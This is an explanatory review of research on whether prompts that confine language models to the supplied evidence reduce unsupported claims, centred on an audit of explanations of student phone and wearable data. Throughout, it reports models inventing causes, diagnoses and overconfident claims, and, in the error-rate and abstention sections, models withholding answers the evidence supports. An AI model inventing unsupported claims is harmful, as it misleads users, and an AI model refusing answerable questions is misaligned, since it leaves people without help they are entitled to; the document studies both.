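# Bounded and Open Prompts for Grounded Explanations: Do Instructions to Stay Within the Evidence Reduce Unsupported Claims?

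## What the two kinds of prompt ask for, and how unsupported claims are counted

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a written instruction, called a prompt. People now use these models to explain all sorts of data, such as a week of readings from a fitness watch, a patient's notes, or the abstract of a medical trial. The replies usually read well, but they often include things that are not in the data, such as a cause for a bad night's sleep or a detail of the patient's history. Developers can try to train models not to add such claims, or run a second check over each answer, but changing the wording of the prompt is the easiest remedy.

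An open prompt supplies the evidence and asks for an explanation, with few or no restrictions. A bounded prompt supplies the same evidence and adds instructions to use only that evidence and to handle gaps, inferences and doubt in specified ways. Researchers compare the two by counting unsupported claims, which are statements the supplied evidence does not justify, whether or not they are true.

### Four instructions

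A full bounded prompt contains four instructions: use only the supplied evidence, acknowledge missing data, separate observation from inference, and match confidence to the evidence. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote a prompt with all four, and an open prompt to compare it with, for an audit of explanations of phone and wearable data. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* includes both prompts.

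The instruction to use only the supplied evidence addresses invented causes most directly. A model can draw on its training text as well as the prompt, and that text contains many examples of students who sleep badly before exams. Restricting the model to the prompt should keep causes of that kind out of the answer. The version by Zhu and colleagues forbids causes "not traceable to the available data" and adds that the model must not assert that X caused Y unless the data contain both X and Y. A model could obey that added rule and still blame a low mood on a short night's sleep if the record contains both. The study's scoring would count this as overreach, because one of its scoring questions is whether the explanation treats a co-occurring signal as a cause.

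Acknowledging missing data matters because an empty field is ambiguous. The phone may have been off or left at home, or the software may have failed. A model can err by ignoring the blank, or by reading it as a zero and concluding that the person did nothing all day. The instruction should lead the model to mention the gap and leave out any conclusion that rests on it.

Asking a model to separate observation from inference changes the layout of its answer more than the content. The model could list every invented cause under the heading "interpretations" and still comply. Labelled guesses are, however, easier for the reader to discount. Writing out the observations first may also make it harder to build a long explanation on two numbers, but that is a guess that needs an experiment to test it.

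The instruction to match confidence to evidence changes the verbs used in claims. The prompt in the audit suggests hedges such as "may suggest" and "is consistent with" for sparse or indirect evidence. This should reduce overconfident wording, but hedging a claim doesn't add support for it, and a model that hedges everything will also hedge claims that the data plainly establish.

The open prompt also sets some limits. It asks the model to separate observations from interpretations "where possible" and to flag weak or missing evidence, and both prompts tell the model not to fabricate evidence. The bounded prompt mainly makes the reminders stricter, turning them into "hard constraints" and adding the ban on untraceable causes and a rule against citing causes that come after the day in question. Comparing the two therefore tests strict rules against mild ones, and probably understates the difference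 between the bounded prompt and a bare "why did I sleep so badly?" Both prompts ask the model to explain what may have contributed to an unusual day, so the bounded prompt asks for causes but also comes close to prohibiting them.

### A constructed example

The following record is invented. A watch logged sleep from 02:10 to 06:45 one night, or 4 hours 35 minutes. Over the previous 30 nights, the same person slept on average from 23:25 to 06:45, or 7 hours 20 minutes. The activity field is empty. A model might write any of the following four sentences about this record.

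| Candidate sentence | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Sleep lasted 4 hours 35 minutes, against a usual 7 hours 20." | Observation | Both figures are in the record. |
| "The night was short because sleep began late; the wake-up time was the usual one." | Supported inference | The record does not state this, but the delay of 2 hours 45 minutes equals the whole shortfall. |
| "There are no activity data for the day, so its effect on sleep is unknown." | Acknowledged gap | The sentence names the missing field and concludes nothing from it. |
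| "Stress about work probably kept this person awake." | Unsupported claim | Nothing in the record bears on work or on stress. |

Stress may well have kept this person awake, in which case the last sentence is true but still unsupported. A supported sentence can also be false. If the watch sat on its charger until 02:10 while its owner had been asleep since eleven, the first sentence is false even though the record supports it. Zhu and colleagues base their measure on this distinction between truth and support. They use the term "epistemic overreach" for an explanation that implies more than the available evidence can justify, even if it contains nothing obviously false.

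For explanations of this sort, support is also more practical to count than truth. A grader can compare a sentence with the record, but checking whether it is true would take evidence that neither the grader nor the user has. For example, nobody has an independent record of why someone slept badly on a given night, and often the person doesn't know either.

### Two error rates

A prompt that reduces unsupported claims may do so by making the model say less about everything. Catching this takes two rates, each with its own denominator:

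- Unsupported-claim rate = questions the evidence does not cover on which the model makes a claim anyway ÷ all questions the evidence does not cover.
- Unnecessary-withholding rate = questions the evidence does cover on which the model declines to answer ÷ all questions the evidence does cover.

Take another constructed case: 20 questions about a set of sleep records, of which the records settle 12 and leave 8 undetermined.

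| Behaviour of the model | Unsupported-claim rate | Unnecessary-withholding rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "insufficient data" | 0 of 8 (0%) | 12 of 12 (100%) |
| Answers everything | 8 of 8 (100%) | 0 of 12 (0%) |
| Tells the cases apart, with mistakes | 2 of 8 (25%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |

The model in the top row has a perfect score on the first rate, but it is useless because it refuses every question. A single accuracy figure does not help much, because it depends on the mix of questions. The model that always refuses gets 8 of these 20 questions right, or 40%, but it would get 90% on a test with 18 undetermined questions and 2 settled ones. Neither rate counts wrong answers to covered questions, which are ordinary mistakes and need their own count.

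*How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, by Kim, Choi and colleagues, measures the trade-off on a simpler task than explanation. Small models were given pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or leaves it undetermined. With a plain prompt, Qwen3-4B correctly labelled 89.2% of the undetermined pairs. A prompt that stressed uncertainty raised this to 97.0%, but it cut the model's success on contradictions from 80.7% to 53.6% and its accuracy over all pairs from 85.8% to 75.4%. Mistral-7B's success on contradictions, already poor at 18.7%, fell to 1.2%. Anyone who checked only the undetermined pairs would have missed these losses. The experiment used only a few hand-written prompts, and another wording might reduce accuracy less.

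Free-text explanations are harder to score this way because they aren't lists of questions with known answers. Zhu and colleagues ask 16 yes-or-no questions about each explanation, each about a form of overreach. The epistemic overreach (EO) score is the share of "yes" answers, so 0 is best. None of the questions is about whether the explanation left out something the data cover. An explanation that said only "insufficient data" would presumably score 0, so a second measure is needed to tell whether a low EO score is a good result.

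### Who does the counting

Checking thousands of explanations for sentences that go beyond the evidence takes more reading than most research groups can pay for, so many experiments use a model judge, a language model that scores the outputs of other models. The judge receives the evidence, the explanation and a rubric, which is a fixed list of questions, and returns a verdict on each question. Researchers then add up the verdicts. In the sensor-data audit, the judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was told to "Judge only from the row content" and not to use common sense to rescue an explanation. This matters because the unsupported explanations that most need catching are those that sound plausible, and a judge that fills in gaps from general knowledge will accept them.

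A judge of this kind can fail in the same ways as the models it scores, and two judges can disagree about the same answer, as experiments on partly answerable questions show. People disagree about overreach too. When two of the audit's co-authors separately read 100 explanations, they agreed in 75.0% of cases on whether there was any overreach. That figure measures how clear the rubric is, but not how often the judge would agree with either of them.

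### Origins in 2023

Early work on grounding instructions used tasks that a simple program could score, so it needed no model judges. Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023), in *According to*, took their idea from the journalist's phrase "according to sources". They added different instructions to ordinary factual questions, and the one that worked best was to use "only information that can be attributed to Wikipedia". They aimed to make the model quote text it had memorised in training, so the prompt resembles a bounded prompt but supplies no evidence.

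Their measure, the QUIP-Score, is the share of 25-character strings in an answer that occur word for word in Wikipedia. General text scores about 17%. On a standard set of factual questions, ChatGPT scored 32.8% with no added instruction and 37.0% with the best one. Asking it to use Reddit instead lowered the score to 26.5%, which suggests that the meaning of the instruction mattered and not just its presence. The other models' relative gains ranged from 5% to 105%, although the smallest models in two families gained nothing. Answers that quoted more also tended to have fewer errors. In a hand check of 50 answers per QUIP band, 20% of those in the lowest band contained invented material, compared with 6% in the highest. But an answer with more quotation could still be wrong. When asked to complete Smokey the Bear's slogan about forest fires, one model answered "Only you can remember" and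 backed it with an explanation that contained more Wikipedia wording than before.

In a follow-up, *Verifiable by Design* (2024), the same kind of instruction raised the QUIP-Score of Llama-2-7B-Chat only from 34.9 to 36.2, while training the model to quote raised it to 54.5.

*Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to testing the bounded prompt, since it supplies a passage and compares ways to keep the model to it. The simplest change added "based on the given text" to the question. Another presented the passage as the words of a narrator called Bob and asked for the answer "in Bob's opinion", on the theory that a question about someone's opinion directs the model to what that person said. One test used passages altered to contradict what the model had memorised. In one passage, for example, a singer called Bosco replaced Lady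 Gaga as the headliner of a Super Bowl show. With a plain prompt, GPT-3.5 gave the memorised answer in 35.2% of the cases where it gave either that answer or the altered one. Adding the short phrase cut this to 16.6%, and combining the Bob framing with a written instruction cut it to 9.1%.

Zhou and colleagues also measured something close to the two error rates. They used 113 multiple-choice questions about recent news, each with retrieved documents and an "I don't know" option. For 50 of the questions, the documents did not contain the answer. On those 50, GPT-3.5 correctly chose "I don't know" 30.6% of the time with the plain prompt and 87.8% with Bob and the instruction. The added caution did not reduce its accuracy on the answerable questions, which stayed at 100%.

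For Llama-2-7B-Chat with three worked examples in the prompt, the same change of wording raised success on the unanswerable questions from 69.4% to 91.8% but lowered it on the answerable ones from 56.5% to 43.5%. The test is small, so this amounts to about eleven more unanswerable questions handled correctly and eight fewer answerable ones. The worked examples had already lowered the score on answerable questions by more than the wording did, since the model got 88.7% of them right without the examples. Some of the additional failures on answerable questions may be wrong choices rather than refusals. All these models are now several generations old, but the figures show that the same prompt can reduce correct answers on one model and not on another.

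### What developers advise

The instructions have since become standard advice. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a page in the documentation for its Claude models, recommends giving the model explicit permission to say "I don't know" and telling it to use only the documents provided. For long documents, it suggests having the model first extract exact quotes and then work from them. The page also describes having the model check its draft by looking for a quote to support each claim and deleting any claim without one. This goes further than any of the four instructions because the model tests individual sentences after writing them. Anthropic says permission to admit uncertainty "can drastically reduce false information", but gives no figures and does not discuss how many good answers might be lost as a result.

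OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* offers sample instructions for uncertain cases. The model should point out when a question is ambiguous, then either ask up to three clarifying questions or give two or three interpretations with their assumptions labelled. It should never fabricate exact figures, and should prefer "Based on the provided context…" to absolute claims. Including labelled interpretations is sensible because it gives the model an alternative to overclaiming or refusing.

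For a later model, however, OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* recommends starting over with the smallest prompt that still does what the product requires, instead of carrying over every instruction from an older prompt. A developer who follows this advice would have to retest whether each rule in an inherited bounded prompt still reduces unsupported claims, and whether it now causes the model to withhold answers that the evidence supports.

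## An audit of sensor-data explanations: design and overall results

The audit by Zhu and colleagues uses records from three studies that followed American college students through their phones, wearable devices and questionnaires. StudentLife covers one ten-week term at Dartmouth College, GLOBEM covers several years at the University of Washington, and CollegeExperience covers several years at Dartmouth. The researchers selected 829 days, from 432 students, on which a student moved less, slept less or reported a lower mood than usual. Each study contributed 100 days of each kind, except that StudentLife had only 29 qualifying low-mood days.

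Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-5-nano each explained every day six times, once with each prompt at each of three levels of evidence. The lowest level held only activity, sleep and mood, and the highest added context such as the academic calendar. This produced 18 explanations per day and 14,922 in all. Both prompts covered the same days with the same models and evidence, so neither could score better by getting easier days. All three models are small, however, and a product built on a leading model might start from a different level of overreach.

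### How a day is flagged

Zhu and colleagues compare each student with that student's own recent past. They subtract the student's recent average from the day's value and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how much the student's values usually vary. A day counts as anomalous if the resulting z-score is −1.0 or lower. The model then receives the records for that day and the two days before it, along with the student's baseline.

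Suppose a student sleeps 7 hours 20 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of one hour. A night of 4 hours 35 minutes has a z-score of −2.75, which is clearly unusual. But a night of 6 hours 15 minutes also qualifies, at −1.08. If the readings followed a bell curve, about 16% of days would fall at least one standard deviation below the average, or roughly one a week. One of the published cases is a six-hour night with a z-score of −1.01.

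Many of the flagged days therefore probably had no particular cause. Both prompts still tell the model that the measure "deviates substantially" from the student's baseline and ask what may have contributed. For the six-hour night, a good answer might be that the student sleeps this little fairly often and there isn't much to explain, but neither prompt suggests that option.

Some of the records are also odd. One GLOBEM day is in the set as a poor night's sleep, although its record lists 25.67 hours. The note on this case mentions a "processed feature", so the number may not be hours asleep in a single night. The most useful reply would have pointed out that the figure makes no sense as it stands, but the scoring gives no credit for noticing this.

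### The 16 questions

The researchers built the scoring rubric by reading 100 of the generated explanations, sorting the ways these explanations went beyond the data into categories, and refining the categories using earlier work on phone sensing. The final version has 16 yes-or-no questions in five groups, called dimensions.

| Dimension | A "yes" means that the explanation contains |
|---|---|
| Causal attribution (3 questions) | a cause the record does not support; a co-occurring signal treated as a cause; a mechanism that the record does not show |
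| Missing context (3) | no mention of a relevant gap; a blank treated as normal behaviour; assumed context |
| Confidence (3) | speculation presented as clear or likely; too little hedging for thin evidence; a broad conclusion about the person from a few days |
| Temporal inference (4) | events in the wrong order; evidence moved to the wrong time; a later event blamed for an earlier one; a cause and effect that do not fit the timeline |
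| Diagnostic inference (3) | an unsupported health condition; an unsupported state of mind; an unsupported warning of a serious problem |

The EO score is the average of the answers:

EO score = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₆) ÷ 16, where each x is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

Suppose a record mentions neither stress nor work, and an explanation of it says, "Stress about work probably kept this person awake." A strict judge could answer "yes" to five questions because the sentence gives an unsupported cause, proposes a mechanism the record does not show, assumes something about the person's work, infers a state of mind, and calls all of this probable. The score would be 5 ÷ 16, or 0.31.

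If the model also blamed late coffee and a noisy neighbour, the score would stay at 0.31, because the questions covering those claims are already marked "yes". The EO score therefore counts the kinds of overreach in an explanation, and two explanations with the same score can contain very different numbers of unsupported claims. All 16 questions carry equal weight, so hinting at depression adds as much to the score as omitting a hedge, although most readers would find the hint more worrying.

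The four temporal questions almost never received a "yes" in this audit. Because they make up a quarter of the score, they lower every average. Without them, all the scores would be about a third higher, but the percentage difference between the prompts would barely change.

### The two prompts side by side

Both prompts begin with the same request to explain the anomalous day, and then their instructions diverge.

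| Subject | Open prompt | Bounded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Use the sensing data below. | Use only the listed evidence. |
| Causes | Avoid unwarranted certainty about causes. | Propose no cause that is untraceable to the data. Claim that X caused Y only if the data contain both. |
| Missing data | Flag missing evidence, and do not read a blank as a negative finding. | Treat blanks as missing, and acknowledge key gaps explicitly. |
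| Observation and inference | Separate them where possible. | Separate them clearly. |
| Confidence | Flag weak or indirect evidence. | Hedge when evidence is sparse or indirect. Never assert causal certainty. |
| Time order | No rule. | Cite no cause from after the day in question. |

Each prompt gives most of its instructions twice, once in sentences and once as fields in the data file. These fields are labeled "soft reminders" in the open prompt and "hard constraints" in the bounded prompt.

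### Overall results

The bounded prompt lowered the average EO score in all three datasets, by about two-fifths.

| Dataset | EO score, open | EO score, bounded | Change | "Yes" answers per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StudentLife | 0.168 | 0.098 | −41.7% | 2.7 to 1.6 |
| GLOBEM | 0.139 | 0.083 | −40.3% | 2.2 to 1.3 |
| CollegeExperience | 0.142 | 0.090 | −36.6% | 2.3 to 1.4 |

The stricter wording removed about one flag (a "yes" on the rubric) per explanation and left between one and two. The reduction barely varied by kind of day, staying between 39.0% and 39.6% for activity, sleep and mood. It varied much more by model, with GPT-5-nano's score falling by around 60% and Qwen-2.5-7B's by less than 20%. Paired statistical tests indicated that the overall reductions were very unlikely to be due to chance. A developer would also want to know how the remaining flags were distributed,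 since an average of 1.6 could mean that most explanations had one or two, or that half had none and the rest had three or more.

Causal claims were the most common problem. Under the open prompt, the judge answered "yes" to 39.4% of the causal questions in StudentLife, 29.5% in GLOBEM and 32.5% in CollegeExperience. That is roughly one causal flag per explanation, and a little over 40% of all flags. Confidence came next, at 23.2% to 26.3%, followed by diagnosis at 16.7% to 22.0%. The models usually described the unusual day correctly and kept the events in order, but then added a reason that the record didn't contain.

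Errors about missing context were rare even under the open prompt, at 1.7% to 3.5%. Eliminating all of them would have lowered the EO score by at most 0.007, but the bounded prompt lowered it by 0.052 to 0.070. The rule about acknowledging gaps therefore cannot explain much of the improvement directly. It may have helped indirectly, if models speculated less about inactivity after noting that an activity reading was missing. The open prompt also told models to flag missing evidence, so the low error rates don't show that models handle gaps well without instruction.

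Zhu and colleagues report that causal and diagnostic overreach fell most consistently. Confidence overreach fell less consistently, even though the bounded prompt supplies hedging phrases. They point out that "may suggest stress" is still overreach if nothing in the record relates to stress. Readers may also remember the suggested cause better than the hedge.

### Two low-activity days under the bounded prompt

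The paper summarises a handful of judged explanations, including two bounded ones for similar days in StudentLife. In April 2013, one student had a day with almost no recorded activity and 13.86 hours of sleep, more than usual for that person. Llama-3.2-3B received these figures along with data on phone use and conversation. Its explanation included a disclaimer that the reason for the low activity could not be determined conclusively, followed by possible interpretations. The judge answered "yes" to five questions, for a score of 0.312. The problems it flagged included an unsupported cause, an inferred health condition and, despite the disclaimer, overstated certainty.

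Another student's record from the same month showed even less activity after 11.65 hours of sleep. GPT-5-nano described the low activity, noted the long sleep, compared the day with the two before it, and gave no cause. It scored 0. The two cases differ in student, model and level of evidence, so we can't tell from comparing them why one explanation failed and the other didn't.

The second explanation stayed within the evidence but did not answer the question. Someone who asks why they barely moved on Saturday learns only that they barely moved and slept a long time, which they could have read off the chart. A careful analyst would probably add that a person who sleeps for nearly twelve hours has fewer waking hours in which to move, since that is mostly arithmetic. Under this rubric, however, that remark could be flagged for treating a co-occurring signal as a cause.

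The EO score doesn't account for supported points that an explanation leaves out, so the audit cannot show how many reasonable inferences the bounded prompt suppressed. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this and write that a bounded explanation is only "more disciplined with respect to the evidence at hand", which doesn't make it correct or complete. Also, no students read the explanations or said whether they helped.

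### What the comparison isolates

The 37% to 42% reductions measure what strict rules add to mild ones, so they probably understate the benefit over a prompt with no rules. However, the data file for the open prompt also states that there are "No hard restrictions on causal language". A model could take this as permission to speculate, which would make the reductions larger. An ordinary user's question would contain neither the mild rules nor this statement, and it is hard to say which had more effect on the open prompt's scores.

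Both prompts also ask what may have contributed to the day, and this request could itself produce many of the causal claims. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested the effect of the request with six scenarios about companies adopting generative AI, each with a correlation that could not establish a cause. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, withheld the causal judgement in 91.7% to 100% of their answers when asked for academic scrutiny, but in only 6.7% to 18.3% when asked for practical advice on the same figures. When the practical prompts asked for concrete recommendations or a rationale, 1 answer in 200 was suitably cautious.

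The question in the audit is milder than a request for business advice, but Okumura's results suggest that the request for causes produces some of the remaining overreach, and that changing the question might reduce it more than a stricter rule would. "What does this record establish about the day?" is an obvious alternative to try.

Another part of the remainder may arise because the bounded prompt allows a causal claim when both events are in the data, while the rubric can count the same claim as overreach. In the two published cases where the bounded prompt failed, the judge instead flagged causes with no support in the record, excess certainty and inferred conditions, so both failures were real violations of the prompt. Two chosen examples can't show how common the conflict is, but counts for the rubric's overreach question under each prompt would.

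### The judge and the human check

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the explanations from a spreadsheet with a column naming the prompt, so the judge was not blind. It could have been lenient with explanations labelled as evidence-bounded or held them to a higher standard, and the results don't show which. Deleting the column would have been easy and would have removed the most direct cue, though it wouldn't have blinded the judge completely, because bounded explanations often have recognisable headings and disclaimers.

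The human check compared the two co-authors only with each other, so it does not settle the matter. They agreed 75.0% of the time on whether there was any overreach, and on 86.3% of the individual questions. Chance could account for much of the second figure, because the answer to most questions is "no". Two people who each said "yes" at random to 12% of the questions, close to the judge's average, would agree 79% of the time.

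Their EO scores for the same explanation differed by 0.091 on average, or about one and a half questions, which is more than the whole effect of the bounded prompt (about one question). This disagreement does limited damage to the comparison because random differences largely cancel out over thousands of explanations, and the two sets of scores were strongly correlated (0.817). A consistent bias towards one prompt is a bigger threat because averaging can't remove it. Zhu and colleagues accept that automated judging may introduce systematic bias and suggest repeating the scoring with other judge models. A blind human comparison of a few hundred matched pairs would be a more direct test.

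### Testing one instruction at a time

The audit changes all four instructions together, so it can't show which of them reduced the overreach. To find out, researchers would have to switch each instruction on and off separately. Testing all 16 combinations on the 829 days, with one model and one level of evidence, would take 13,264 explanations, fewer than Zhu and colleagues generated. No such experiment seems to exist for explanations of data, but experiments on other tasks come close to isolating a single instruction.

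Ebrahimzadeh and Salili tested the instruction to use only the supplied text in *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026). They inserted invented facts into condensed versions of Balzac's *La Comédie humaine* and asked four models questions about the resulting texts. One prompt asked for the most logical answer or a reasonable inference from the story. The other kept the same wording but added strict rules, such as to admit not knowing when the answer is not in the text. In the table, "faithfulness" is the score for avoiding fabrication, and "facts found" is the score on questions whose answers appear word for word in the text.

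| Model | Faithfulness, standard to strict | Facts found, standard to strict |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 74.1% to 89.8% | 96.4% to 90.3% |
| Deepseek-v3.2-chat | 86.7% to 91.2% | 99.4% to 98.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 86.5% to 87.0% | 98.4% to 98.0% |
| Claude-4.5-haiku | 83.2% to 82.4% | 78.7% to 78.8% |

The rule helped one model a great deal and another somewhat, and made almost no difference to the other two. ChatGPT-5-mini, which gained most, also had the largest loss. With the longest text it could accept, the rule lowered its score for facts found from 89.0% to 72.0%, because it often claimed not to know things that were in the text. This test has a cleaner contrast than the audit and also measures unnecessary withholding. But looking up a planted fact is much simpler than explaining a bad week, and the judge, GPT-5-mini, was also one of the models tested. *Hallucination as output-boundary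 misclassification* (2026) found a similar trade-off in older OpenAI models. An instruction to abstain reduced unsupported answers from 30–50% to 0–6%, but two of the three models then declined 10% of the answerable questions.

The nearest test for causal claims is the second half of Okumura's experiment. After the model gave each piece of practical advice, Okumura asked it in one more sentence to reconsider its judgement "from the perspective of causal relationships". Depending on the model, between 71.4% and 100% of the revised answers showed the caution missing from the first ones. The models could evidently recognise the problem but had left it out of their practical advice. This is encouraging for a bounded prompt, because causal claims are the largest part of the overreach in the sensor data.

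However, the models received the reminder after giving a first answer, so they had a second attempt as well as a new instruction. The same words in the original prompt might have less effect. The correct response in all six scenarios was also to withhold judgement. An answer counted as cautious if it called the evidence insufficient, named specific obstacles such as a missing control group, and proposed further checks. A model that did all three regardless of the evidence would have passed every time, so the experiment cannot show whether the reminder also makes models doubt causes that the evidence does establish.

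*When Interpretations Persist* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of separating observation from inference. It studied an assistant that watches video from a person's point of view, tracks where the person looks, and keeps notes for later use. Seeing someone look at a tomato is an observation, while noting that they are about to cut it is an inference. Qwen3.5-9B wrote two notes about each moment, using two prompts that both restricted it to the evidence available at the time. One prompt asked for a single fluent interpretation, and the other asked for four labelled fields: what the model observed, what it inferred, what was uncertain, and what period the note covered.

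Two of the researchers compared 500 pairs of notes. Unsupported claims were 8.8 percentage points less common in the labelled notes, and overcertain claims were 10.2 points less common. If the model had only moved its guesses under a new heading, only overcertain claims might have fallen, so the drop in unsupported claims suggests that the labels also changed which claims the model made. However, the two researchers could recognise the labelled format, so they weren't blind either.

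Ding and colleagues also checked how the notes affected the assistant's later answers. When the model had been wrong about all three of the earlier moments it was drawing on, fluent notes turned a correct later answer into a wrong one 13.7% of the time, compared with 6.0% for labelled notes. When the model had been right about all three, fluent notes corrected a wrong answer 50.6% of the time and labelled notes 47.9%. The labels removed more than half of the harm and about a twentieth of the benefit. A second model, GLM-4.6V-Flash, showed a similar reduction in harm.

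Even this experiment does not isolate the effect of one instruction. Two of the four fields deal with uncertainty and time, and the researchers tested the format only as a whole. The prompt for fluent notes also invited the model to suggest the person's "plausible next behavior", while the prompt for the labelled format described claims about the next action as especially uncertain. Some of the difference may therefore come from these opposing instructions about prediction. Running the labelled format with the same invitation to predict would show how much of the improvement comes from the labels.

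## The same audit by model and by amount of evidence

The two-fifths reduction that Zhu and colleagues report is an average over three models, which responded very differently to the same rules. The table shows each model's average EO score with the open prompt, then with the bounded one.

| Model | StudentLife | GLOBEM | CollegeExperience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.214 to 0.080 (−62.5%) | 0.207 to 0.080 (−61.4%) | 0.200 to 0.082 (−59.2%) |
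| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.121 to 0.066 (−45.8%) | 0.054 to 0.042 (−22.6%) | 0.090 to 0.060 (−33.5%) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.170 to 0.148 (−12.6%) | 0.155 to 0.127 (−17.7%) | 0.137 to 0.128 (−5.9%) |

Flags fell by about two per explanation for GPT-5-nano, by 0.2 to 0.9 for Llama, and by less than 0.5 for Qwen. Each model wrote a third of the explanations, so GPT-5-nano accounted for roughly two-thirds of the overall reduction in StudentLife and three-quarters in the other two datasets. Averaging only Llama and Qwen gives reductions of 26%, 19% and 17%, so the headline figure would have been about half as large without GPT-5-nano.

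The bounded prompt also changed which model looked worst. GPT-5-nano overreached most with the open prompt, but with the bounded prompt its overreach scores were more than a third lower than Qwen's. A team that compared the models using an open prompt and dropped the one with the most unsupported claims would have dropped GPT-5-nano, which improved most with the bounded prompt.

The judge could see the prompt label, which might have biased it towards bounded explanations. But the label was the same for all three models, so if the label alone had made the judge lenient, Qwen's scores should have fallen about as much as GPT-5-nano's. Headings and disclaimers could still have biased the judge if GPT-5-nano used them more consistently than Qwen did.

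The kind of day affected scores much less than the model did. Open-prompt scores averaged 0.149 for low-activity days, 0.151 for short sleep and 0.143 for low mood. The content of the explanations did vary by kind of day. Explanations for low activity tended to mention workload or disrupted routines, those for short sleep mentioned fatigue or stress, and those for low mood mentioned distress or social difficulty. GPT-5-nano's scores fell a lot for all three kinds of day in every dataset, while Qwen's changes were smaller and less consistent.

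### Does the starting score explain the difference?

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the bounded prompt has the greatest effect when the open-prompt score is high, and a smaller or less stable effect when a model is already cautious. This is partly arithmetic, because the bounded prompt can't reduce the number of flags in an explanation that has none.

It fits both GPT-5-nano, which started highest and fell furthest, and Llama's results taken alone. The audit covers nine combinations of dataset and evidence level for each model. In six of them, Llama's score started between 0.117 and 0.131 and fell by 31% to 52%. In the other three, it started at 0.023 or below and rose.

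In StudentLife, Qwen had more room to improve than Llama but improved less. Its score started at 0.170 and fell 12.6%, while Llama's started at 0.121 and fell 45.8%. The contrast is just as clear at the lowest level of evidence, where all three datasets supply the same kinds of data. There, Llama started between 0.123 and 0.131 and lost about one flag per explanation, while Qwen started between 0.169 and 0.177 and lost between 0.3 and 0.6 of a flag. Qwen's reductions didn't track its own starting scores either. Its largest percentage fall was from 0.144, but its score rose slightly from a start of 0.151.

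The type of overreach doesn't obviously explain this either. Qwen scored high on unsupported causes and diagnoses, the two types that the bounded prompt reduced most consistently across the audit, so most of its errors were of kinds that the rules can reduce in other models.

A better guess is that the models differ in how well they follow a list of rules. With the bounded prompt, GPT-5-nano scored between 0.064 and 0.089 in all nine combinations, and Llama scored between 0.059 and 0.084 in the six where it had started above 0.1. The two models had very different scores before but nearly the same scores after, with 0.9 to 1.4 flags per explanation, while Qwen mostly stayed above two. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* offers some support from a simpler task, where the same instruction to abstain worked fully on two OpenAI models but only partly on an older one. But the audit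 doesn't separately measure how well the models follow the prompt, so this remains a guess. One way to test it would be to count violations of rules that have little to do with overreach, such as the rule to put observations and interpretations in separate sections.

### Three levels of evidence

The levels of evidence, called E1, E2 and E3, are nested, so E2 contains everything in E1, and E3 contains everything in E2.

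| Level | StudentLife | GLOBEM | CollegeExperience |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Activity, sleep, mood | Activity, sleep, mood | Activity, sleep, mood |
| E2 adds | Conversation, phone use, ambient light | Calls, screen use, Bluetooth, Wi-Fi | Conversation, calls, phone unlocks, app use |
| E3 adds | Calendar, classes, deadlines | Location, academic calendar, term label | Location, academic calendar, term label |

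At E3, the academic information in StudentLife is specific to each student, so the input might show that a student had an assignment due. The other two datasets supply only the university's calendar, which is the same for everyone in the cohort. Both prompts include a warning not to treat this calendar as evidence of a student's private schedule.

The next table lists the open-prompt scores at E1, E2 and E3. The combined E2 figure for GLOBEM is the average of the three models' published scores. Overreach could fall from E1 to E3, because a model given more facts has fewer gaps to fill with invented ones.

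| Dataset | All models | Llama | Qwen | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StudentLife | 0.170, 0.167, 0.168 | 0.123, 0.117, 0.123 | 0.175, 0.175, 0.159 | 0.211, 0.208, 0.223 |
| GLOBEM | 0.164, 0.126, 0.125 | 0.123, 0.023, 0.016 | 0.177, 0.143, 0.144 | 0.193, 0.213, 0.215 |
| CollegeExperience | 0.165, 0.160, 0.102 | 0.131, 0.123, 0.016 | 0.169, 0.151, 0.090 | 0.194, 0.207, 0.200 |

In StudentLife, the additional evidence made no difference to the average score. The averages fell in GLOBEM and CollegeExperience, mainly because of Llama, which accounted for about nine-tenths of the net fall in GLOBEM and about three-fifths of the fall in CollegeExperience. Qwen accounted for the rest of the fall in CollegeExperience. GPT-5-nano scored slightly higher at E3 than at E1 in every dataset.

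Llama's drops are also strangely abrupt. Its score fell by about four-fifths between E1 and E2 in GLOBEM, and by almost nine-tenths between E2 and E3 in CollegeExperience. Zhu and colleagues suggest that added evidence can anchor an explanation in observed signals. A small model given a much longer data file may also have repeated the readings instead of explaining them. Either change would improve the EO score equally, but reading a few dozen of these answers would show which one occurred.

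Zhu and colleagues argue that context can also make explanations worse because it supplies material for plausible stories. They think StudentLife had the highest overall score because its records are easy to interpret. For example, a deadline on Friday and a short night on Thursday suggest that the student stayed up to work, but the record doesn't show that. The scores by level support only part of this argument. At E1, which includes no personal context, the three datasets have almost identical averages of 0.164 to 0.170. StudentLife ended up highest because the other two datasets' scores fell, and its own score did not rise when the deadlines were added. The personal context may have cancelled out a benefit from the extra data, but the averages can't show that.

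GPT-5-nano with the bounded prompt is better evidence for the argument. Its score rose at each step from E1 to E3 in all three datasets: from 0.070 to 0.082 to 0.088 in StudentLife, from 0.064 to 0.087 to 0.089 in GLOBEM, and from 0.074 to 0.082 to 0.089 in CollegeExperience. The total increases are only 0.2 to 0.4 of a flag, but they are consistent and occur in the model that responded best to the rules.

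The bounded prompt's rule about causes may contribute, because it allows any cause that the model can trace to the record. For a low-activity day at E1, the only other signals are sleep and mood. GLOBEM adds seven more by E3, and each is another candidate cause. In one published GLOBEM case that fits this description, GPT-5-nano received a student's low-activity day at E3 with the bounded prompt and used the added signals to suggest what had contributed to it. The judge answered "yes" to four questions.

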